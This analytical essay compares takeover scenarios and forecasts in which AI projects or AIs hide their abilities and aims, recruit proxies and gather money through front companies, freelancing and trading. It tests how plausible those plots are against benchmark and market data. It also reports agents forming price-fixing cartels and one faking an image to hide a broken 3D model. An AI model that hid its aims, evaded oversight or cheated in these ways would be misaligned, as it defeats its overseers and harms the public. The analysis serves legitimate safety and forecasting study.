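| Scenario | Who hides | What they hide | Money and machines | Who acts for them | What ends the secrecy |
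|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omega Team | A team in a known company | The AI's ability, the owner and the aim | Online tasks, films, inventions | Companies, proxies, unwitting staff | Outsiders learn parts, never the whole |
| Bostrom's outline | An AI | Its plan | Business or hacking | People it manipulates | The AI acts openly |
| Sable | An AI | Its ability and aim | Theft, fraud, freelance work | Proxies, bribed researchers | Nothing |
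| *AI 2027* | A company, then its AI | The AI's ability, then its aim | Open sales | Officials who trust its advice | A leak, then mass killing |
| AI Futures Project on a chief executive | The chief executive | Whom the AIs serve | Open sales, merged computing | AIs, staff, politicians | The public gets used to it |
| Clymer | An AI | Its aim | Developer's infrastructure, hidden bases | Recruited collaborators | War and open attack |
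| *Signals in the Noise* | An AI | Its growth | The laboratory's computing | No one in particular | Strange use of resources |

Tegmark hides the project's owner, while all the recent scenarios in the table start inside an AI developer. *AI 2027* is the only one of these in which much depends on people hiding from the public how good an AI is, and even there the AI's aim matters more in the end. In Sable's story, in Clymer's and in the one about the chief executive, the decisive secret is the AI's aim or whom it serves.

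In Tegmark's Nautilus excerpt, the Omegas also work inside a company that sells ordinary AI products. They start hiding their ownership when they want to sell what Prometheus makes without revealing Prometheus. OpenBrain can instead sell a weaker model under its own name and keep the best one secret. It earns $35 billion a year openly, so it has little to gain from a chain of nominees.

I wouldn't make a stronger claim about the field as a whole, because a handful of stories is a small sample and two of them come from the same group.

 

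Some scenarios don't fit the pattern. *Advances in Agentic AI* (2025), which promotes its authors' own technology, imagines a country that gains control of another through share purchases and board seats. The Washington Times (2025) describes a scenario from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in which nobody hides anything. People come to rely on AI systems they can't understand, and the models "kind of accidentally take over the world".

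The stories also differ in how long the secret has to last. Clymer's story takes about two years. In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, Yampolskiy argues that an AI that doesn't age could spend decades gathering resources and trust until people couldn't manage without it. Waiting is only safe for an AI that has no rivals. Within months of its release, Sable worries mainly that another company will build a competitor. The AI in *AI 2027* can wait because it has already merged with its Chinese counterpart.

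*AI 2040: Plan A*, released by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, forcing AI companies to be more open and spreading power across more companies and countries (Axios, *First look*, 2026). These measures would make most of these plots harder, and a secret lead like OpenBrain's would be difficult to keep.

### What a story can prove

Yudkowsky and Soares predict only the ending of Sable's story, not the events that lead to it. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page on their book's website, they write that every detail is another chance for the story to be wrong, and that the plot arbitrarily follows one route among many. In the book, they compare this to a game against the chess program Stockfish, where a human can't predict its moves but can predict who will win.

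A vivid, detailed story can be very unlikely even if every step in it looks reasonable, because the probabilities of the steps multiply. If a plot has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole plot has a chance of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At 70% a step, the chance drops to about 3%.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that many routes lead to the same outcome, and that ten or a hundred stories would be more convincing than one. Suppose each route has a 5% chance of working. If n routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 40% for ten routes and over 99% for a hundred. But if all the routes depend on the same premise, and that premise has a 20% chance of being true, the chance that at least one works can't exceed 20%, however many there are.

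Clara Collier criticizes one such shared premise in *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review in the magazine *Asterisk*. Collier objects that the story relies on a fast takeoff, a sharp jump from AI that is worse than humans at most intellectual tasks to AI that is better. The book gives this idea two sentences in the introduction and never argues for it. Yudkowsky replied that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff, and Collier disagrees.

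The plot partly supports each of them. Sable can't safely redesign itself until three years after it first appears, so it does most of its hiding before any intelligence explosion. But it becomes able to outwit its makers in a single night, and no other AI can stop it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that blocking one route wouldn't help. According to *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, also on the book's website, a superintelligence would find another, perhaps by starting a religion or by some means that nobody can foresee. The prediction is therefore very hard to test, since no finding about banks or company registers could count against it. It also gives no reason to expect front companies in particular. Collier insists that details matter because different takeover stories call for different policies. Collier is right about rules on company ownership, which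 would affect only some of these plots.

The chess comparison also has a weakness, which is that nobody has seen a superintelligence compete against humanity, whereas people know Stockfish beats humans because it has done so many times. *AI 2027* also compares writing its later chapters to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, but it uses the comparison as a reason to doubt its plot.

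Kokotajlo and his colleagues endorse their route to some extent, since their stated goal is predictive accuracy. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and they argue that being concrete exposes questions they would miss in an abstract forecast. Still, they call the task impossible and consider their forecast much less grounded after 2026. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

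They also point to Kokotajlo's record. His 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, got many things wrong but foresaw chip export controls and $100 million training runs. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that a reader who missed the date could take it for a garbled but basically reasonable history of the following years. This record is a good reason to take his technical forecasts seriously, but it is much weaker evidence about secret plots, because the successes they cite concern technology, spending and trade policy, which people could follow in public.

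## Why would a project hide, and could it stay ahead in secret?

The Omegas and OpenBrain both keep their best AI to themselves, although a company that announced such a system could attract money, staff and customers, so they must expect to gain more from secrecy than they give up. They also need to stay ahead for as long as the secret lasts, because a rival with an equally good AI would compete away their profits even if it had never heard of them.

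### What the leader is afraid of

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, predicts that the first AGI will be a closely guarded secret for some months. By AGI he means an AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive job. Its developers would fear a public backlash and worry that competitors would race harder to catch up. Privately, they might also fear being shut down. The Manhattan Project's leaders hid it from Congress partly because they thought Congress might cut off its funding.

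A project might also hide to prevent theft. A rival could steal a model capable of AI research and use it to close the gap, and anyone who knew what the model could do would know it was worth stealing.

A project might also hide to avoid being taken over by a government. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), argues that openness about capabilities could make nationalisation more likely, because it would show a government when and where to step in. Openness about methods and code could make nationalisation less likely, since a government can't easily seize something that many groups in many countries know how to build. But a developer that publishes its methods gives away its lead. To keep both its lead and its independence, it has to hide how good its AI is.

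Christiano thought a dominant firm was "significantly more likely" to lose many of its assets to confiscation than to get away with stealing wealth faster than the world economy creates it. He was replying to diegocaleiro, who had suggested in the comments under KatjaGrace's chapter summary that a project could win through such theft. Christiano gave no probability for either outcome. He thought AI looked better suited to productive work than to war, which also takes large investments in personnel and equipment. He allowed that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well against a completely unprepared world, but he would be surprised if the world were still unprepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible.

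diegocaleiro answered that an AI could create other AIs that count as separate entities, so that nobody could hold it accountable for what they did. Front companies would give a human group a similar defence. Before a government can confiscate a dominant firm, it has to know that there is one, and four hundred medium-sized companies with different names on the register don't look like one. This is a reason to hide the owner even if everyone knows about the AI. The defence fails once somebody connects the companies, because a state can then seize them like any other property.

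Kokotajlo expects even a power-hungry project to tell the American president its secret. If it didn't and an employee spoke out, the White House might become alarmed and shut the project down, whereas a president who already knew would see the employee as a traitor. A commenter under the essay objects that the president would then end up with the power himself, through nationalisation or subtler pressure. The Omegas avoid this by telling no government, but that leaves them without a protector if someone talks.

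Secrecy may do little to hide a project from its best-informed rivals. Kokotajlo points out that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did, and he expects the Chinese government to find out about AGI too. He used to oppose openness because he thought it would start a reckless race, but he now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway. If he is right, a secret project mostly hides from the public and lawmakers, and gains less time over its competitors than its leaders might hope.

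### What the project gives up

Secrecy makes hiring harder. Bostrom notes that AI researchers like to publish because it builds their reputation, and that this motive is probably strongest among the most capable young ones, who have the most to gain from showing what they can do. A secret project needs these people. It also loses prestige and a chance to compare its work with outside standards. It can run public tests on its own AI, but it doesn't know how its rivals' unreleased models would score.

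Secrecy also makes it harder to raise money, because investors like to see users and revenue, and a secret product has neither to show them. The project can confide in a few backers, which adds people who might leak the secret, or it can earn the money itself, as the Omegas do.

The project also has no customers using its AI to learn from. Kokotajlo says his prediction could fail for this reason, because developers can hardly conceal an AGI that has to learn from millions of interactions with customers. He expects this won't be necessary if AGI arrives within a few years. Front companies would provide some of the missing information. Anna's firm Kite, for example, could see from its sales which games people like. But its players would never talk to the AI behind the games, so Anna wouldn't learn how it handles requests from millions of strangers.

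Secrecy may do the most harm to safety. Kokotajlo writes that in a secret project, only a few dozen people would be responsible for working out whether the AI is trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. He estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. Bostrom adds that developers can probably fool themselves about an AI's safety more easily than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback on the abilities. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result of a secret project is a misaligned AI that its makers believe to be aligned.

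A secret lead does help safety in one way, by letting its holder slow down. Bostrom gives the example of an AI that needs six more months of work on control after it is otherwise finished. In a close race, a team that did this work might lose to a less careful one. The Omegas can spend years being careful because no competitor is close to them.

A hidden project has no public legitimacy, and gaining it gets harder the longer the project stays hidden. Bostrom expects openness about goals to build trust, since competitors who think they will share in the benefits have less reason to cut corners. A project that comes out of hiding has to explain both its goals and its past deceptions. Kokotajlo imagines leaders who hold on to power because they fear being tried for earlier reckless decisions, and who ask their AIs how to avoid a trial.

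### Hanson's objection to Tegmark

Even a project with every reason to hide needs a lead worth hiding. In *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, his review of *Life 3.0*, Robin Hanson asks why anyone should believe that the Omegas could get one. ("Foom" is slang for a very sudden intelligence explosion.) His objection covers four claims that the story needs:

1. There is a simple, general method that makes a computer better at thinking as such, so that it can then learn any particular task with modest data and hardware.
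2. One small team finds this method.
3. The team keeps it secret for long enough.
4. No other team is close.

Hanson doubts the general method because students mostly learn specific skills and are bad at transferring them, even from a lecture to a slightly different exam question a month later. People don't spend their early years becoming "smart" without learning much about anything, and then use that intelligence to learn one skill after another. The closest precedent he can find is human ancestors acquiring the general abilities to talk, reason and copy each other. Those abilities didn't appear suddenly, and humans took roughly a million years to take over.

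Tegmark supports the method by arguing that evolution worked under constraints that engineers don't have. A brain has to assemble and repair itself and use little energy, so he suspects there are simpler ways to build a mind. Hanson sees no reason to give this suspicion much weight.

Hanson observes that technology has mostly improved gradually and that teams have usually had only modest leads over their rivals. Tegmark argues that a team with a fast enough way to grow could stay ahead of everyone. Hanson replies that this is little evidence of how likely a team is to find one. Tegmark also advises people who are sure that something won't happen to be humble, which is fair advice but applies equally to people who expect a small team to win.

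The four claims are also in tension with each other. A simpler method gives a small team a better chance, but rivals can also discover it more easily, and one careless conversation could reveal it.

Bostrom's paper suggests that a small team would have the best chance when other developers publish their discoveries. If every developer has to make all the discoveries alone, large groups have a more than proportional advantage, unless the successful design is extremely simple. If everyone publishes and the winner only adds the last idea, a group's chance is roughly proportional to its size, so a team with 1% of the world's researchers would have about a 1% chance of finding that idea first. Such a team should want all other developers to be open while it keeps its own final step secret.

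### Byrnes and the gaming computer

In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) defends claims close to those Hanson rejects, though he argues mainly against Christiano's view of gradual progress. He expects that language models will never reach superintelligence and that someone will instead discover a different kind of learning algorithm, similar to the one in the human brain.

His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million units. The design has to be simple enough to fit in the human genome, and people have used it, unmodified, to invent farming, science and computers. Nobody knows how it works. This directly answers Hanson's point about students. An individual student may transfer skills badly, but people can learn industrial design or how to pilot a new robot without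 any change to the brain's design.

Byrnes guesses that about one gaming graphics card would be enough to train an AI of this kind and to run it at human level and human speed. Once the method does anything impressive, he expects that reaching superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 more person-years of research. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years in two years. He reads *AI 2027* as assuming millions of person-years for the same step.

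He answers the objection that someone would already have found such a method by arguing that people sometimes miss simple, valuable ideas for a long time. His examples include wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin.

A team with this method might hardly need to hide. Language models are already so useful that a new approach would attract little attention or money until it could do something they can't, and by then, in Byrnes's view, it would be nearly finished. He expects most companies to be looking elsewhere, which could also help the team stay ahead. A large company that was interested would probably get results first, because an early, inefficient version would run best on a huge cluster.

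Byrnes's theory still fits the Omega story awkwardly. A project that runs on a few graphics cards doesn't need a film studio to pay for data centres. He expects no public release before superintelligence, partly because the developers would feel little pressure to earn money and would rather keep improving the AI. Front companies could be useful only after that. The leading group would also have little time to be careful. Byrnes thinks that even with excellent secrecy and a big lead, it could slow things down by months at best, whereas the Omegas take years. Once the method got out, tens of thousands of groups around the world could use it.

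Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance disagree with him about language models. He offers his figures as guesses, often with an "I dunno". The cortex shows that an efficient general learning algorithm exists, but not that it is easy to find or that only one team would find it. Byrnes notes that decades of work and billions of dollars haven't been enough to find it. He also says that the relevant researchers publish their toy models openly, so several groups could be one step away at the same time.

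### How long leads last

Language models have usually held the lead only briefly. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compares them using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted little more than three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a model typically keeping it for about seven weeks.

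The developers also release models at nearly the same time. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagships from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within ten days. Anthropic's own comparison put its new model ahead on most tests, but a Google model beat it on AutomationBench. A company can therefore lead overall and lag at some kinds of work, which matters to a project that wants to earn money in many industries.

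Open-weight models, which anyone can download for free and run, aren't far behind either. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average gap of four months since January 2026, up from three in their organisation's previous estimate. Open models limit how long a secret project could charge high prices for work that the best AI of a few months earlier could do. They also help a small team get started, because it can build on a nearly up-to-date model and concentrate on the one idea it hopes nobody else has.

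Countries keep their leads longer than companies do. According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps of four to fourteen. A project that united the American developers would therefore start with a longer lead than any one of them has now. The chief executive in the AI Futures Project's story arranges such a merger.

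These figures count against Hanson's opponents, but they come from years without an intelligence explosion. During one, even a seven-week lead could be decisive, because the same lead in time means a larger gap in ability when ability doubles faster.

The index also covers only models that outsiders can test, and developers have better ones they haven't announced. Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that the public typically learns of a new capability three to nine months after it first exists. If company A develops a capability L months before company B, and they wait a and b months respectively to release it, the public sees a lead of L + b − a months.

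Suppose developer A appears to lead developer B by seven weeks (1.6 months) in public. If A waits nine months to reveal its progress and B waits three, A's real lead is 7.6 months. If A waits three months and B waits nine, A is actually more than four months behind. Public rankings can therefore be wrong about the size of a lead and even about who has it. If all developers wait equally long, they are all far ahead of what the public sees, but the gaps between them are still only weeks.

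Once AI speeds up a company's research, the same delay before a release hides more progress, as with OpenBrain's delayed releases. Outsiders see larger and larger jumps, even though progress may feel smooth inside the company.

### Models the public can't use

By late 2026, the gap between released and unreleased models was public knowledge. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) is based on accounts from more than two dozen people who knew about the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. The sources are anonymous, and the article gives no test scores, so it is unclear how many months ahead the unreleased models were.

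Mathematics provides evidence that outsiders can check. Mills cites a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years, which a mathematician at Anthropic produced with an unreleased research version of Claude. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, names him as Levent Alpöge. It adds that the communities behind Lean, a program for checking proofs, and its library Mathlib said they had formally verified the result. According to Mills, an unreleased OpenAI model also helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems.

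In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, Sable avoids this very problem because a proof would attract too much attention. The real companies kept their models private but publicised what the models could do, which brings some of the prestige that Bostrom counts among the private benefits of openness. Some people inside the companies were also already talking to a reporter. These cases show that a developer can have a much better AI than it sells, but not that it can keep outsiders from knowing about it.

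The proof also affects the dispute about Byrnes. In 2025, he cited a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of something nobody had found despite a million-dollar prize, and he expected language models to remain mundane research tools. A language model at one of the largest AI companies then helped produce a proof. Neither report makes clear how much of the work the mathematician did. Still, the result makes it harder to assume that the important ideas will come from a small group using some other method.

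Restricted access doesn't always mean a company is hiding a better AI. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations that pass its checks, but TecAdmin describes it as the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety criteria and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to Exame, neither company has announced a general halt to releases.

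According to Mills, both companies have nevertheless discussed keeping their best future models for internal use only. If they did, they would have a reason for holding back a model that was unrelated to seizing power, and an outsider couldn't easily tell a cautious company from one planning to seize power. Public rankings would also become less and less reliable as a measure of who was ahead.

Kokotajlo proposes that companies promise to publish their internal models' best results, and to let at least ten thousand outside researchers use those models, once their AI reaches certain test scores. He isn't confident about the details. Such promises could make it much harder for OpenAI or Anthropic to maintain a secret lead, but nobody would think to ask for one from a team like the Omegas, because even their colleagues consider them dreamers.

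## How fast could a hidden AI project earn money?

The growth rate of a project that reinvests everything it earns depends on how much it gets back for each dollar it spends and how long that takes. If every dollar comes back as r dollars after t days, the money doubles every t × ln 2 / ln r days. For the Omegas on MTurk, r is 2 and t is a third of a day, which gives the eight-hour doubling time in the tale. A drug that returned a thousand times its cost after five years would grow the money more slowly, doubling it about every six months, because a thousandfold increase is about ten doublings.

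The formula works only while customers want more of what the project sells. After that, the project has to find another market or grow more slowly.

### Online piecework

Clients spent $966 million through Upwork, a large online marketplace for freelancers, in the second quarter of 2026, according to IT Business Net's *The Future Of Work And The Laptop Lifestyle* (2026). That is about $10.6 million a day across all kinds of work. A project earning $1 million a day there would take in nearly a tenth of that. If its earnings kept growing eightfold a day, as the Omegas' do at first, they would equal all spending on Upwork about 27 hours later. Fiverr, a competitor, is smaller, with 2.4 million buyers who spend an average of $373 a year, or about $2.5 million a day in total.

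AI is also shrinking the part of this market that would suit a secret project best, because few clients will pay a stranger $50 for a blog post that a chatbot can write. Demand for freelance writing fell by roughly 30% within eight months of ChatGPT's launch, and Upwork's chief executive told investors that AI had reduced activity on contracts of $500 or less.

The remaining work is better paid, but clients increasingly want to know who is doing it. IT Business Net describes a shift toward people whom clients already trust, and notes that Google, Cisco and McKinsey have brought back in-person job interviews after candidates used AI to cheat or to impersonate others. Thousands of invented freelancers with new accounts would do badly in such a market, but they would no longer need to hide that they use AI. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork from November 2026, found that clients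 ask for AI in a growing range of work, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets. Clients might therefore attribute an unusually good result to a freelancer's skill with AI tools.

The best evidence on how much of this work an AI can do comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Each project includes a brief and the work that a professional delivered, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The projects were worth about $144,000 in total. In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of them but earned only $1,720, or 1.2% of the total, because the jobs it got right paid less than average. Evaluators judged 45.6% of the AI deliverables to be of poor quality and 35.7% to be incomplete, including some eight-second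 videos for clients who had asked for eight minutes.

As of 10 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 held the record at 41.3%, according to the Dutch news report *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026). The next best model scored 21.3%.

These scores allow a rough estimate of whether the business would be profitable. In July, when the record was 15.8%, the test's developers let the leading model spend up to $150 per project, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The average project costs $633. If the AI spent its full budget every time and clients paid only for acceptable work, $150 would bring in about $100 at July's success rate and about $261 at November's. The November figure is $1.74 per dollar spent, close to what the Omegas make on MTurk. If clients paid after two weeks, the money would double about every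 17 or 18 days.

That estimate could be too low, because many projects don't use up the budget. It could also be too high, because AI may still do best on the cheaper jobs. Half the projects cost $200 or less, and spending the $150 on a $200 job would bring back only about $83.

A freelancer who disappoints 59% of clients won't keep many of them, so the AI also has to recognise its failures before it delivers them. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge for this kind of work approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%, so at most about a third of the approved work was good enough. In one case, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. A judge has to open the model to notice this, and today's agents are bad at operating 3D modelling software.

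The test also leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the test's tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that an AI could do a whole job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

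### AI agents in charge of a business

Besides finishing commissions, running a company requires managing stock and money over months, and mistakes add up. In an early simulation, *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to stock its vending machine, decided that the business had collapsed and announced its closure by email. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee, the agent emailed again to complain of unauthorised charges.

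Newer agents rarely fail so badly, but most are still mediocre managers. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent 40,000 yuan and 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days. The agents chose products, set prices, ordered stock and paid 35 yuan for each visit to a machine. Their competitor, a simple program that reorders stock by fixed rules, ended with about 211,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 309,000 yuan, but the other four models finished between 92,000 and 148,000.

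The failures were careless management mistakes. In one run, Kimi K3 ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times, although the warehouse already held 2,158 units of one product that wasn't selling. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sent someone to restock a machine two days in a row, although sales between the visits had earned only about 5 yuan. GLM-5.3-Flash corrected a set of impossible orders, then placed the same impossible orders again five days later.

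GPT-6.1 Sol multiplied its money by 7.7, doubling it every 61 days on average. But Shi and colleagues also found that daily growth slowed over time in 13 of the 15 runs. The agents were limited to twenty machines, which could reach only a limited number of customers. A secret project could keep adding machines, though each would need a site, a contract and someone to refill it.

Another simulation adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000 in the simulated year, and says even the top models make only a small fraction of that. Some models also cheat. According to *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) by Andon Labs, the company that built the simulation, Claude Fable 5 misbehaved and found ways to justify it to itself. It formed price-fixing cartels in most runs, according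 to Distill Intelligence, a site that tracks company news. In a real market, a cartel could easily draw investigators to a front company, even if they had never heard of the AI.

The trials with real money have been small. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop lost money in its first month. Employees talked the model into discounts, and it sold metal cubes below cost and passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15. Newer models and stricter procedures mostly ended the weekly losses later that year, but people could still talk the agents into bad deals. In 2026, the agents Luna and Mona managed physical shops. Distill Intelligence puts Mona's sales at 44,000 Swedish kronor, a few thousand dollars, and says the agent lost money on one event in exchange for publicity. The site gives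 no profit figure, and customers may have come because an AI ran the shop.

Ethan Mollick's November 2026 post on One Useful Thing, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, describes an experiment that comes closer to a front company. Mollick told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that tells equipment salespeople which parks and water projects cities are planning. It read public agendas from 201 local governments, produced the first issues and wrote a marketing plan. This took very little human work, but the post reports no earnings, and the model still has to persuade salespeople to pay for an unknown newsletter.

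### Films, games and software

Building digital products may soon be the easy part of making money from them. An Anthropic engineer used Fable 5.2 to produce a working prototype of an operating system in eight days, with over 1,000 agents writing and testing code, according to TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*. The Omegas' plan to make a hit game in a day is still far-fetched, but less so than when Tegmark wrote about it.

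Selling the product is harder. The Omegas take *The Elder Scrolls V: Skyrim* as a model for their game, which earned over $400 million in its first week, according to the Nautilus excerpt. But *Skyrim* was the fifth game in a series, and many buyers already knew what they were getting. A front company with no past would have to advertise or wait for word of mouth. Films would take up even more of the public's time. To sell 200 million 45-minute episodes a day, the Omegas need people to watch for a total of 150 million hours a day, most of which they would otherwise spend on something else.

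Competition also limits income, because the project can charge a high price only for products that the next best AI can't make. On the Remote Labor Index, the runner-up completes about half as many projects as the leader, so up to half of the leader's work might already face competition from another AI. A secret project could have a much larger lead, but it would face more competition as public models improved and got cheaper. For example, Fable 5.2 costs about 20% less to use than its predecessor from two months earlier, at $8 per million tokens (pieces of text) that it reads and $40 per million that it writes.

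This helps buyers of films and software more than their producers. If an animated series costs almost nothing to make, so does a rival series, and the market fills with cheap entertainment. The Omegas have no rivals with costs this low, and human studios can't match their prices.

### Trading

Trading seems to suit a secret project because a buyer of shares doesn't need to explain how it chose them. But large trades change the price. A buyer who wants more shares than are on offer at the current price has to pay more for the rest, and studies of many markets have found that the price change grows roughly with the square root of the order's size.

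Suppose a trader's forecasts are worth 0.5% per trade, and an order of $1 million moves the price by 0.1%. The trader makes $4,000 on a $1 million order and $18,000 on a $9 million order. On a $25 million order the trader makes nothing, because the order moves the price by 0.5%.

A better AI would raise this ceiling. Doubling the value of its forecasts from 0.5% to 1% would raise the highest possible profit in the example from about $18,500 to $148,000, because under the square-root rule that profit grows with the cube of the forecast's value. But the money still has to come from other traders, who may leave the market if they keep losing.

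Renaissance Technologies is a secretive American investment firm founded by the mathematician Jim Simons. Its Medallion fund earned an average of about 66% a year before fees between 1988 and 2018, according to Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019). At that rate, money doubles every 16 months. But the firm paid out the gains and limited the fund to about $10 billion in its later years, because its methods would have worked less well with much more money. By 2005 it had bought out the last outside investors, leaving a fund for insiders.

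A return of 66% on $10 billion is about $18 million a day. Few businesses earn so much while revealing so little about how they do it, and Renaissance has kept its methods secret for decades despite being well known. But the firm took years to reach this level, and the Omegas' film company has over five times as much daily revenue after three months.

Jane Street, a New York trading firm, made much of its money in India without the public noticing. In July 2025, the Indian market regulator SEBI put the firm's profits there at about $4.3 billion between January 2023 and March 2025, or roughly $5 million a day. SEBI accused Jane Street of buying bank shares and futures in the morning to push up an index, while making much larger bets that the index would fall, and then selling the shares and futures. In an interim order, SEBI barred the firm from the market and impounded about $567 million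 of allegedly unlawful gains. Jane Street denied manipulating the market. It deposited the money, regained access later that month and appealed the order.

In 2024, Jane Street sued two former traders, claiming that they had taken a valuable strategy to a competitor. The lawsuit helped expose the secret it was meant to protect, because a court hearing revealed that the strategy involved Indian options. SEBI began looking into the matter after press reports about the lawsuit. The case also suggests that trading profits can quickly become conspicuous when they come from a single market. A secret project could spread its trades over many markets and companies, but its combined profits would have to be much larger than Jane Street's in India to match those in the tale.

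### Inventions

A better battery could eventually earn more than piecework, films and trading combined, but someone has to test it, build a factory and find manufacturers willing to use it. In the tale, Prometheus spares the engineers most of the trial and error, but the factory must still be built.

Robots wouldn't yet save the project much time. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. A very capable AI might design much cheaper robots, which would make the past trend a poor guide, but people would first have to build those robots in existing factories.

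A project could earn money sooner by licensing its designs to existing manufacturers instead of building factories, but a large manufacturer would want samples, tests and a partner it could sue if the patent turned out to be invalid. Drugs would take even longer to earn money, because regulators would still require trials even if the project could predict perfectly that a drug works.

Inventions are slow to make money, but they are a fairly good way to stay rich after losing the lead in AI, because a patent can last for twenty years. A film studio that depends on a better AI starts to lose its advantage as soon as a rival catches up, which now takes weeks or months among public models. The owner of a battery patent can keep collecting royalties long after everyone has an equally good AI, unless one of those AIs finds a different way to make a battery that is just as good.

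### The fastest growth in the open

The Omegas' income itself is no longer hard to imagine. Anthropic's annual revenue run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and over $65 billion by the end of July 2026, though the second figure comes from a single unnamed source who spoke to Reuters. That figure would equal about $178 million a day, more than the Omegas' film company makes per day after three months.

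Anthropic's run rate grew 7.2-fold in 212 days, doubling about every 74 days. The film company in the tale grows four times as fast, so the tenfold growth it achieves in two months would take Anthropic about eight. Anthropic had also spent almost five years hiring staff, winning customers and raising money before this growth began, whereas the film company had existed for a month.

| What grows | Time to double |
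|---|---|
| Revenue of the Omegas' film company (fiction) | About 18 days |
| Assets of the best agent in the simulation by Shi and colleagues | About 61 days, and slowing |
| Anthropic's run rate, January to July 2026 | About 74 days |
| Medallion, before fees, if it had kept all its profits | About 16 months |

Anthropic can sell the same model to a bank, a games studio and a hospital, and let them try it and find uses that the company never thought of. Its investors know what they are paying for, so it can buy computing power long before revenue from customers covers the bill. A secret project has to work out what each industry needs, build a product for it and sell that product under a name nobody knows. If one of its companies becomes famous for excellent work, the others can't use that work as a reference.

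Owning many companies would raise the project's total revenue but not its growth rate. If a hundred companies each double their revenue every 100 days, their combined revenue also doubles every 100 days. The total is a hundred times larger than one company's, which may matter a great deal. To make it grow faster, the project would also have to found new companies at an increasing rate, which would require more and more directors, bank accounts and staff.

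A secret project could earn more than an open AI company because it can keep everything it gains from using its own AI. Anthropic sells access to its AI, and customers keep most of what they gain from it. The difference in earnings could be very large if the AI were good enough to do whole jobs. A commission on the Remote Labor Index costs the client $633 on average. An AI that completed one at that price within the July budget of $150 would leave its owner at least $483, though the projects that the best agent completed in 2025 were worth only about $290 each.

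For growth as fast as in the tale, though, several conditions would have to hold at once. The AI would have to run its companies well without much human help, which none of the trials has yet shown. Its products would have to appeal to people who know nothing about the seller, as a 49-cent episode might, and their market would have to be large enough to absorb tenfold growth in two months. Customers would have to pay quickly, and while the growth lasted, no competitor could have an AI good enough to drive down the price. A secret project with only a modest lead would probably grow more slowly than Anthropic, because it would face similar competitors without an established name. With a very large lead it might grow faster, but no real company provides evidence for that.

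### Paying for secret work in a known laboratory

A laboratory that already sells AI can raise money more easily. Like OpenBrain, it can use sales of a weaker model to pay for work with a better one. The weaker model only needs to be slightly better than competitors' models, so the laboratory can keep the rest of its lead to itself.

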